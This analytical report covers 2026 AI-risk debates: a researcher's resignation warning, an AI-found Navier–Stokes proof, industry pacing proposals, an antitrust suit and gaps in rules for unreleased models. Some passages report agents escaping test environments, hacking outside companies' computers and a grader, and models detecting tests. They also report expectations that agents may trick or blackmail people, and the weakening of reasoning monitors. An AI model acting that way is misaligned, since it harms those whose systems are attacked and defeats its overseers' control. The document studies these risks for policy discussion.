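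Coxon did not mention the proof or Astra in the passages of his post that reporters quoted, in his published remarks to Axios, or in his Wall Street Journal interview, which To Vima republished. Hall noted in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Coxon told Wired the Hugging Face breach in July had spurred him to speak out. Coxon had also signed a statement that month calling for tools to slow AI development, so his concern predated both Astra and the proof.

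Reporters linked Coxon's resignation to the proof and to Astra. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) mentioned OpenAI's briefing on the proof, mainly because the company had used it to disclose that a stronger model was already in training. The Journal referred to Astra when it wrote that OpenAI had said its latest model represented artificial general intelligence, presenting Brockman's personal opinion as the company's position.

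### Coxon's argument

Coxon's argument starts from the companies' efforts to build AI systems that do AI research and so produce more capable successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company directs its research towards self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the forefront. He had "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue until AI systems were improving themselves. Coxon told the Journal that people in the industry had begun to use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame".

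He then argues that nobody knows how to control such systems. Pachocki's essay explains why in more detail than Coxon did. Developers have two main ways to make a model behave well. They can reward good behaviour during training, but the model may not behave as well in situations the training did not cover. Or they can build on the well-behaved characters a model has absorbed from its pretraining data, but training it hard on very difficult tasks can then teach it to bend its good-sounding reasoning to get the result. Pachocki also admitted that monitoring a model's written reasoning was becoming less reliable. Coxon added that models now detect when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Good behaviour in a test the model has detected is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

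In Coxon's account, competition keeps any one company from stopping. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described the same problem in July. Every laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone lets the others get ahead.

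Coxon's claim is too strong if it means that no company can stop at all. According to Semafor, Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI had stopped training the model behind the Hugging Face breach, and Nolan wrote that both companies had paused training to investigate such incidents. These pauses were short and had a specific cause. Coxon's claim is more convincing about a slowdown of a year or more, which neither company had attempted alone.

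From these points Coxon concludes that AI could kill everyone, which is the step he supported least. An AI system that humans cannot control might refuse commands, as he told the Journal he feared, but it would also need a reason and the means to do something lethal. Pachocki's essay partly addresses this. He expected some agents to pursue their own objectives and to trick or blackmail people into helping them, and he listed engineered pathogens among the dangers that AI might make possible. In his post, Coxon relied more on testimony, writing that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. That is evidence of what well-informed people think, but it would be stronger if they had also explained how it would happen.

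Coxon told the Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", meaning the end of 2027. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) quoted him calling the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". However, he told CBS News, in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, that today's AI was safe to use.

Coxon asked researchers at AI companies to consider whether to keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or to "call for different conditions". He went further in the Journal, saying that no company could responsibly develop AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks unless governments intervened or the industry slowed down together. Fortune's AI reporter complained that the post left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. That description is fair, because Coxon wrote the post for colleagues,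 although 150 million other people saw it. Senator Bernie Sanders suggested a next step, a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

### Hubinger's estimate

Researchers had resigned from AI companies with dire warnings before, but this time a senior colleague who was staying agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as continuing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

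Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, added in a personal capacity that the more senior an AI company's employees are, the more concerned they tend to be. He wrote that the plan, to the extent there was one, was to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models.

These statements are about different outcomes over different periods. Nolan also cited a figure from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts.

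| Source | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | "Could"; no figure |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Marks | Extinction or something similarly bad | Possibly the next few years | "Could"; no figure |
| AI Impacts survey | AI advances cause extinction or something similarly severe | No deadline | 5% (typical answer) |
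| AI Impacts survey, asked about losing control of AI | The same | No deadline | 10% (typical answer) |

Hubinger's figure is the probability that every human dies because of AI by about 2036. He did not make it conditional on anyone building superintelligence, and it excludes disasters that some people survive. It also does not imply that he agrees with Coxon's date. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* reports that Hubinger stressed that current models present relatively low risk and that his concern was self-improvement arriving sooner than expected, so he probably does not think the risk is spread evenly.

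Hubinger is considerably more pessimistic than the survey's typical respondent. Nolan thought the survey's 10% was close to Hubinger's estimate, and the numbers are similar, but the survey covered more outcomes and had no deadline. The survey also shows how rough such estimates are. The typical answer doubled when the question was narrowed from any catastrophe caused by AI to one caused by losing control of it, although the narrower outcome cannot be more likely.

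The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, not a measurement or a company forecast. Many serious researchers put the risk far lower, and some put it at practically zero because they do not expect such a jump in ability. Hubinger's statement about the missing plan is better evidence than his percentage, because he runs the work he was describing.

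Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered Coxon officially in the days after he resigned. Anthropic did not immediately comment to the Journal and had issued no statement when The Next Web published its article. Neither company replied to Scientific American. The closest Anthropic's leadership came to responding was an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, four days after the post.

### Security experts and other critics

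The most substantial objection came from computer security specialists. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents". On this view, an AI model that breaks out of a test and into a company's systems is a new kind of intruder, and defenders have decades of experience dealing with intruders. Dinaburg would not predict the future and admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. But if the immediate danger was agents accessing systems they should not, he thought better security was a more attainable place to start. Hall presented this as a case for tighter oversight instead of panic.

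The objection is serious because Coxon relied on the same incidents, telling Axios that they made the danger evident. If better isolation of the test machines would have prevented the break-ins, they are evidence that the companies were careless, and the rest of his warning about extinction is a forecast. Anthropic took a similar view at first. In July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that should have been cut off from the internet, and it blamed its operations more than the models' alignment.

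Anthropic's later findings are the best reply. In the week Coxon resigned, after finding a fourth case, the company concluded that faulty test set-ups had given the models the opportunity to break in, but that the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to do it. Sealing the test machines properly would have prevented the break-ins without removing that recklessness, and a more capable model may find a way out that nobody had thought to seal. But Pachocki noted that the agents in the Hugging Face breach had kept to one rule, against manipulating people to get access. They were reckless with other companies' computers, which is quite different from wanting to harm anyone.

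Not all security experts were reassured by the comparison with ordinary intruders. Existing defences are designed for human attackers, who have to sleep. Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at the security company HackerOne, told Hall that when 10,000 agents coordinate, "it's the power of the collective", and that a smart and motivated collective will eventually find a way in. In August, more than 100 organisations, including HackerOne, Trail of Bits and Anthropic, signed a letter released by OpenAI that called for collective action on cyberdefence.

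Better security and a slower pace are compatible, and most people on both sides wanted better security. They disagreed about whether it would still be enough once models were much more capable. The incidents of 2026 cannot settle that question, because people were able to stop the models involved.

The computer scientist Cal Newport objected more narrowly. He argued that the worry was agents that run for long periods without supervision, rather than AI in general, and that companies could simply stop building them. Such a limit is easier to define than a halt to superintelligence, but the companies are competing to build these agents, so they would face the same problem of which one stops first.

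Others doubted that Coxon had added anything. According to Fortune (2026), more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, and what was new was the size of his audience and the public's greater readiness to listen. That is a reason not to treat his post as new evidence, but it does not weaken his argument. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) raises the suspicion that Anthropic's talk of extinction is a form of advertising. This does not explain Coxon's warning well, since he had given up his stake in the company's success. It does not explain Hubinger's well either, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and few companies would choose to tell investors at that moment that they have no plan for controlling their main product.

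### What the proof adds to the argument

The proof supports Coxon's claim about racing more than it supports his other claims. A rumour about a rival led OpenAI to start an effort that cost millions of dollars. Five days later Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd to anyone who had understood the stakes. OpenAI's effort does not strictly contradict his statement, because the company said it kept its usual safeguards in place, but it does show how quickly these companies react to each other.

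The proof also makes self-improvement somewhat more plausible. Agents that can pursue an original line of mathematics for 88 hours may be able to do the same in AI research. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by focusing on it, but had not made this a priority because self-improvement and the automation of alignment research were more urgent. If mathematical research was not a priority for the unreleased model either, its success came from a general advance, which is more likely to carry over to other fields than a specially trained skill.

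A computer can check a proof, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a new training method gives a model good values. Pachocki wrote that current methods improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. Mathematical ability is much easier to measure than alignment. The proof is therefore evidence that AI research could speed up, but not that safety research would keep pace.

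The Navier–Stokes run is almost no evidence for the claim that nobody can control these systems. The agents worked on the problem OpenAI gave them, and the company reported no escape. This does not show that they would be safe in other runs, and the size of this one made it hard for people to monitor. Checking each of the agents' 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes for ten seconds would take one person 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work, so OpenAI must have left most of the monitoring to software.

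Coxon cited the Hugging Face breach to support his warning of extinction. The breach is better evidence for his case than the Navier–Stokes proof, because the agents involved did things that nobody had asked them to do. A system that can do in days what specialists had failed to do in decades would be more dangerous if it had harmful aims, but the proof is evidence only of its ability.

### Calls for a slower pace

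On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had called for the means to slow down in a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. As Willison quoted it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories, who soon numbered more than 1,300, included Amodei, Pachocki, Marks and Coxon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed, arguing that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". He was surprised that the discussion was "so filled with doom".

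Altman supported the idea but did not say when he would act on it. In July he told reporters that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he said OpenAI researchers had helped shape the July statement, and he had talked with the White House about building the necessary tools so the government could use them later. He called the Hugging Face breach "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally". In the first week of September he warned G20 officials that some things would "go very wrong with cybersecurity" unless people acted urgently. That week OpenAI released Astra, and its next model was already in training.

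OpenAI's announcement of the proof has the same combination. Near the end, OpenAI wrote that building AI systems that people can steer and hold to account "may require more deliberate choices about the pace of progress". It wanted to use what it learned from the new model to "guide and pace" further advances. This wording did not commit OpenAI to slowing down, and the company was still training the model. Two days earlier, Pachocki had written much more plainly that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He thought the strongest argument for continuing quickly was that people would need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI.

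On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet by infecting its computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He did not cite the proof or Coxon's resignation as a reason, and the scenario he described, though alarming, falls far short of extinction.

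Amodei's plan had three parts. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this at once, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

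He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models were then so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, which makes them useful subjects, and he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. This answers the old complaint that a pause would only delay the same problems, but only if the safety lessons from today's models apply to much more capable ones. Pachocki's doubts about how well training carries over to new situations are relevant here too. In November Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next model in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

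Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the September essay on the day it appeared. Critics asked why the companies should set their own pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's point that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Trent wrote that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", meaning it protects the leading companies from competitors. Limits agreed among the leaders could have that effect. The promise of outside evaluators is harder to explain this way, because it burdened Anthropic before anyone else.

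The investor David Sacks had attacked Amodei's support for regulation in August. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that regulation would be a handicap against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". Amodei's third step is meant to meet this objection, but he conceded that verifying other countries' compliance would be hard. Coxon answered that fear of China, like fear of OpenAI, sometimes struck him as excessive and helped Anthropic's staff justify pressing on.

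### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They said the companies had made an agreement that violated competition law. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the plaintiffs said the coordination began with the July statement and dated most of it to 12 September, when the leaders of the other three companies endorsed Amodei's proposals. The plaintiffs argued that subscribers get less for their money if AI improves more slowly than it would under competition. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

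The plaintiffs objected to collective restraint by the companies, which they called a "shortcut", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They did not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, gave a warning much like Coxon's, saying that AI "could kill us all" if profit-making companies controlled its safety through private agreements.

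To win, the plaintiffs would have to show that four executives who publicly praised the same essay had also made an agreement. The essay is weak evidence of one, because Amodei described the coordination as something still to be arranged and acknowledged that parts of it would be legally difficult. He asked the government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" them to talk. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for an antitrust waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the request for an exemption as "a ruse" and proposed their own way to structure safety talks.

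Whatever its chances in court, the suit made Coxon's trap harder to escape. Competition discouraged each company from slowing down alone, and now they also risked having to pay damages if they slowed down together without the government's help. Pausing alone was still lawful, and on 26 September Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, after its agents had escaped from a secure test environment the weekend before.

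## Late September onwards: the proof as an argument for regulating AI

Agus Hasan started his argument from the Navier–Stokes proof, whereas Amodei based his call for a slower pace on hacking incidents and the speed of AI progress. The Jakarta Post, an English-language Indonesian newspaper, put Hasan's article online on 28 September as part of the next day's opinion pages. The article is a signed piece, separate from the view of AI law that the newspaper's editorial board had given a week earlier.

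The Norwegian University of Science and Technology's staff profile *Agus Hasan* describes a professor of cyber-physical systems (machines such as drones, in which software senses and controls physical movement). He has a mathematics degree from the Bandung Institute of Technology in Indonesia. He may be the writer, but the only evidence is the matching name and mathematical background.

According to the article's summary, AI that "outthinks the world's elite mathematicians in under four days" shatters "the myth that human expertise is untouchable". It also warns policymakers that regulation "can no longer wait until tomorrow". As an argument, this has three steps:

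1. AI did in under four days what the best mathematicians had failed to do in decades.
2. Human expertise is therefore no longer out of AI's reach.
3. Governments must therefore regulate AI now.

The second step follows from the first, at least for mathematics. The third needs another premise, because a machine can outdo experts without harming anyone. Chess computers did so in the 1990s, and no government passed an emergency law in response. The unstated premise is probably that society relies on experts to catch errors and misuse, so AI that goes beyond their understanding removes a safeguard, though Hasan may have meant something else.

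The newspaper's keywords for the article include the EU's AI Act, accountability, personal data protection and "Presidential Regulation". Indonesia's government had decided to issue its first general rules on AI as a presidential regulation, which was behind schedule by September.

### Indonesia's overdue rules

Indonesia published a short guideline on AI ethics in 2023 and planned to follow it with a regulation in 2025. The Jakarta Post (2025) reported in October that the government had missed its target and moved the launch to early 2026. Officials were still debating which issues to put first and how each ministry should turn broad policy into concrete rules.

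The plan became two drafts, one on AI ethics and one on a national roadmap for 2026 to 2029. Mondaq described a 27 January 2026 version of the ethics draft, which covered the development, deployment and use of AI in Indonesia and applied to everyone from data providers to companies operating finished systems. By late June the Communications and Digital Ministry had sent both drafts to the State Secretariat, the president's administrative office. Juwita (2026) reported in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* that the drafts set broad principles while trying to attract investment.

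On 28 July the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, announced that other ministries had finished reviewing the text and that it awaited the president's approval. An AI law would come later, according to MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026). Kurniawan (2026) reported in August that the regulation would focus on the growing risks of autonomous systems. Officials said it would require human oversight for higher-risk uses of AI and set duties according to the level of risk.

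The draft had been waiting for the president for a month when OpenAI began training the model that found the proof. The proof could be a reason for him to hurry, but it did not influence the draft's contents.

The Jakarta Post's editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) called relying solely on executive orders and decrees "fundamentally insufficient for a technology this consequential". An Indonesian president can issue or replace a presidential regulation without parliament, but such a regulation cannot create criminal penalties. Parliament can create them by passing a law, which takes longer.

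The board's view and Hasan's are in some tension. A decree is the quickest tool if regulation cannot wait, but if decrees are too weak, Indonesia has to wait for parliament. The government's plan to issue a regulation first and pass a law afterwards would address both concerns, provided the regulation came soon.

On 20 October, *Menkomdigi Ungkap Indonesia Harus Tentukan Kecepatan Pengembangan “AI” Secara Berdaulat* (Sudrajat, 2026) reported the digital minister's view that Indonesia must decide for itself how fast to develop AI. Three weeks later, CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026) reported that the ministry was preparing rules against attacks by AI agents and working with the national cybersecurity agency. By early December there were still no reports that the president had signed the regulation.

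Parliament was further behind. On 17 November, seven weeks after the article appeared, the committee responsible for communications proposed putting an AI bill on the legislative programme for 2027. Its deputy chair, Dave Laksono, said Indonesia still had no AI law and was falling behind Malaysia and Singapore. Putra (2026), in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*, also reported that the committee was still busy with bills on cybersecurity and broadcasting, so it left the legislation body to judge how urgent the AI bill was. That body's chair said the bill could go on the short-term list if its academic study, the background paper that accompanies an Indonesian bill, was ready, and would otherwise probably go on the medium-term list.

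### What "under four days" measures

OpenAI's system took about 88 hours to find the proof, so "under four days" is accurate, though the computer-checked version took slightly longer. But the phrase measures only elapsed time. If 10,000 agents had run for all 88 hours, they would have worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about 100 years of continuous work. The real total was probably lower, because OpenAI moved many of the agents onto the problem partway through. Even so, the contrast between four days and several decades is much less extreme when measured in effort.

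The comparison with "elite mathematicians" also needs some care. Most specialists had been looking for an unforced blow-up, and the agents had people directing their effort and could read mathematicians' published work. It is fair to credit AI with the proof, but less fair to say that it and the experts worked on the same question with the same resources.

These corrections do not help a lawmaker much. Governments also work in calendar time, and if a company can buy decades of agent labour and use it within a week, a regulation delayed by a year may take effect after several generations of models. Hasan had a good point about speed, and Indonesia's own record illustrates it.

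The human steering even strengthens the case for regulation in one respect. People at OpenAI decided what the agents should attempt, how many to run and when to publish, and a law can place duties on those people and their employer. The article's summary refers to "regulating machines", but a court cannot fine a machine. If a system had made those decisions on its own, it would be harder to say who had broken a rule.

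### Experts as a safeguard

People lose less protection in mathematics than in any other field when AI overtakes them, because Lean lets them check a proof without trusting its author. Fortune (2026), writing about the Jacobian counterexample in July, predicted that people would lose one of their last advantages in mathematics when models that write proofs were combined with software that checks them. Even if they do, the same software lets them still decide which proofs to accept.

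Most expert decisions have no equivalent check. No program can confirm that a doctor chose the right treatment, that a bank was right to refuse a loan or that a judge passed a fair sentence. A mistake may go unnoticed for years, or forever. People rely on professional judgement in these fields because no better check is available.

The proof is little evidence that AI surpasses experts in areas where performance is hard to measure, because, as Pachocki acknowledged, AI improves faster at what is easy to measure. The argument that expertise is no safeguard because AI beat the mathematicians is therefore weakest in these areas, which are also where a government would most want a safeguard.

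A narrower worry remains, which is that an official who has read that AI outthinks the world's best mathematicians may trust it too readily with benefit claims or medical records. That risk would justify requiring evidence that a system works for the particular job, whatever it has achieved elsewhere. Indonesia's draft, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses, could require such evidence. The proof would then support regulation mainly because it leads people to overestimate what AI can be trusted with.

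The draft's other main remedy, human oversight, would also be less effective on its own if AI really did outthink experts everywhere, because a human overseer would often be unable to judge its reasoning. The overseer could still usefully stop the system, limit its access or reject an action the system cannot justify, but these powers would not help the overseer spot a subtle error. Regulators would do better to demand results in a form that someone can check independently, as Lean makes possible for proofs.

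Expertise could also decline for a commercial reason. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, wrote in a June essay in Boston Review that the AI industry treats understanding as commercially worthless. Fortune quoted his remark that the industry treats human mathematicians as a "beta version of intelligence". If employers and funders come to share that view, fewer people will train long enough to become experts, even in subjects where AI is not better than they are. Governments would then have fewer independent people to consult about AI. The proof could contribute to this decline, but the remedy would be funding for research and training, which a law on AI products would not provide.

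### Encryption and the route from mathematics to harm

The argument that mathematical skill makes AI dangerous needs an example of a theorem or method that would do damage, because nobody can attack anyone with a blow-up of the Navier–Stokes equations. The Foundation for American Innovation offered encryption as an example the day after OpenAI's announcement, calling it an exception to its view that such results change little in daily life.

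Its concern was public-key encryption, which lets two strangers exchange secrets over a network that others can read. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second, private key that unlocks it. In RSA, a widely used system, the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers. Anyone who finds those primes can work out the private key. A computer can multiply the primes almost instantly, but an ordinary computer would take far too long to find them from their product using any published method.

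Nobody had proved that a fast method for factoring large numbers cannot exist. Confidence in RSA rested partly on the failure of able people to find one after decades of searching. The mathematical results of 2026, such as the answer in May to Erdős's question about points one unit apart, weakened that evidence, though it remained possible that no fast method exists.

In this form, Hasan's second step does lead to danger, because people depend directly on experts' failure to solve a problem. A fast factoring method would itself be an attack, and criminals who had stored other people's encrypted messages could begin reading them. Mathematics could also help defenders, since a proof that some form of encryption is secure would give them a certainty they have never had.

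A fast factoring method would also create a dilemma that the Navier–Stokes proof did not. OpenAI could publish the proof for everyone to read. If it published a factoring method, everyone could use it, and if it kept the method secret, one company would be able to read other people's messages. A sensible rule might require a company that found such a method to give governments and the maintainers of encryption software time to change their systems before publication. But the Foundation for American Innovation's general point about daily life counts against treating every mathematical breakthrough as an emergency.

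### The model that outsiders could not examine

Other opinion writers in the Jakarta Post started from different points. The economist Kaushik Basu (2026), in *How to stop the AI-pocalypse*, wrote about industry leaders' warnings that AI could end humanity. Balakrishnan (2026), in *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security*, took up AI executives' calls to slow down until regulation could catch up. Ruddyard (2026), in *The real warning behind Guterres' AI alarm*, worried that AI was moving power into fewer hands and that countries like Indonesia would become mere consumers unless they built their own capability.

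Ruddyard's concern suggests a better use of the proof, since the important fact for a regulator may be who knew about the model, and when. OpenAI had used the model for a week and held the proof for three days before it told the public on 8 September. Anyone trying to judge the state of AI in the first week of September would naturally have looked at Astra, which Brockman was presenting as the start of the AGI era, but OpenAI was already running a significantly more capable model internally.

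OpenAI could have kept quiet for longer. Competition with Buckmaster and Alpöge may have affected the timing, but no public rule fixed the date.

This gives an argument for regulation that does not depend on AI surpassing experts in general. A company's best model can be well ahead of anything the public can use, and outsiders may have no way of knowing until the company tells them. Some dangers can arise before release, because the company can misuse the model, thieves can steal it or its agents can escape. Some outside body should therefore know what such models can do before they are released. The Navier–Stokes run is good evidence that a company can have a much better model than the public without outsiders knowing. It is not evidence that unreleased models can be dangerous, but the Hugging Face breach is, since the models responsible were still in testing.

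In April, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, had objected to private control of powerful models. Anthropic had released its model Mythos to a small group it chose itself, and businesses and governments outside the group were asking for access so that they could protect their own systems. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that it made no sense that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else", and asked about the countries left out. Those countries knew enough about Mythos to ask for access, but they could not ask for access to OpenAI's model before 8 September because they did not know what it could do.

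Companies already disclose a lot voluntarily, which is one reply to the argument for regulation. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting its agents' attack on Hugging Face and giving Astra its own highest cybersecurity rating, neither of which was flattering. But a company has much less reason to publicise a dangerous ability it has not yet learned to control than a famous proof, so voluntary disclosure may fail in the cases that matter most without outsiders knowing.

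Another reply is that the law usually regulates a product only once it is sold. Car makers can build dangerous prototypes as long as they keep them off public roads. But governments regulate laboratories that hold dangerous viruses, because an accident there can hurt people outside. Whether an unreleased model is more like the car or the virus depends on how well the company can contain it. After the breaches of 2026, the virus is the closer comparison for models that run as agents and can write their own attacks.

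Advance notice would have practical limits. If OpenAI had told a regulator on 2 September that its new model was unusually good at mathematics, the regulator would probably have done nothing, and rightly. A monthly report would have arrived after the run was over. Notice would be more useful if it were triggered by dangerous abilities, such as breaking into protected systems, and if companies had to test for those abilities before they used a new model internally.

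### Which rules reach an unreleased model

The American system for examining new models depends on their release. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give government agencies access for up to 30 days before a broad release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Next Web noted that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval. The 30-day period never begins for a model that a company does not plan to release, however much the company uses it internally.

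One state law comes closer to the problem than the federal order does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, covers models above a set amount of training computation and requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. However, the state does not examine the models itself.

The EU has stronger powers, and they are compulsory. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models if their documentation is inadequate or its scientific panel raises an alert. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reported that the Commission can demand access to a model or its source code, but only once the model is on the market. It also reported that the Commission can restrict sales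 and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A threat to restrict sales would put little pressure on a developer that is not selling its model.

Article 2 of the AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. This wording became important when agents escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments and attacked real computers. That suggests the exemption should not apply, but the companies had not planned the attacks as real-world tests. Some lawyers argue that the exemption means the law does not cover such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

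On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. The investigations could settle how far the exemption extends. A ruling against the companies might still leave the Navier–Stokes run outside the Act, because OpenAI reported no escape and nobody outside the company used the model. In that case, the Commission would have power over an unreleased model only after something had gone wrong.

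EU product law shows another way to write such a duty. Since 11 September, makers of products with digital elements have had to report any flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting it. A similar duty for AI companies could start when they discover a dangerous ability rather than at launch, whether or not they intend to sell the model.

| Rule | What brings it into play | Reach over a model used only inside the company | Force |
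|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | A planned broad release | Only if the developer offers access | Voluntary |
| California's 2025 act | Developing one of the largest models | Summaries of the developer's own risk assessments | Binding, as passed |
| EU AI Act | Putting a general-purpose model on the European market | Disputed | Binding, with fines |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | A company's agreement | Controls and audits within the company | Voluntary |
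| Indonesia's draft regulation | Developing, deploying or using AI in Indonesia | None if the model stays abroad | Awaiting the president's approval |

Even if Indonesia's draft had been in force in September, the government would have learned nothing from it about OpenAI's model. The draft would apply if someone later used that model in Indonesia, and it could govern the many AI products Indonesians already use. These are good reasons to sign it, but they have little to do with the proof. To learn about foreign laboratories, Indonesia depends on the companies, the governments that oversee them or an international agreement.

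### The White House accord

On 29 September, the date of Hasan's article, the White House released the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between President Trump and the leading AI companies. It is only about 300 words long, and Trump described it as "morally binding". *AS Sudah Buat Regulasi AI, RI Jangan Sampai Tertinggal!* (Erik and Sabini, 2026), drawing on a report in Forbes, summarised the four layers of control the companies promised: internal controls on their models' cyber, biological and chemical abilities, internal monitoring, audits by independent outside evaluators, and an independent board committee.

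The accord's stated concerns include models hacking into systems when nobody wants them to, but not mathematics, so it is weak evidence that the proof moved governments to act. It addresses the problem of the unreleased model better than the June order does, because a company can apply these controls throughout a model's development. Enforcement is weak, because a company that breaks its moral promise risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but no fine under the accord itself.

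The headline of the Indonesian report says that the United States has already made AI regulations and that Indonesia must not be left behind. In November, Laksono similarly said that Europe and the United States regulated AI in more depth. This is accurate for Europe, but the US federal measures in question were a voluntary review and a voluntary accord. Indonesia's draft regulation, once signed, would have more legal force than either, though much less influence over the companies building the strongest models.

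Erik and Sabini also interviewed Frederik Gasa, a doctoral student at Airlangga University who teaches political communication. He wanted strict rules because people could no longer tell AI from humans online, and weak digital literacy made this worse. The accord's promises about cyberattacks and weapons would not address these problems, which involve products anyone can use, so a country that copied the accord to catch up would still have to write the rules Gasa wanted.

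The first deadlines came later. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against. That would give them time to learn how each company operates, but it would make their early verdicts hard to compare.

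An auditor working inside OpenAI in the first week of September could have learned about the Navier–Stokes model before the public did. But if auditors report only to a company's board, governments will still learn what the strongest models can do only when the companies decide to announce it.

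## October to December: how the September claims held up

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers that its internal model had written, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* had put the number of problems resolved at more than 100.

### The 722 papers of 6 October

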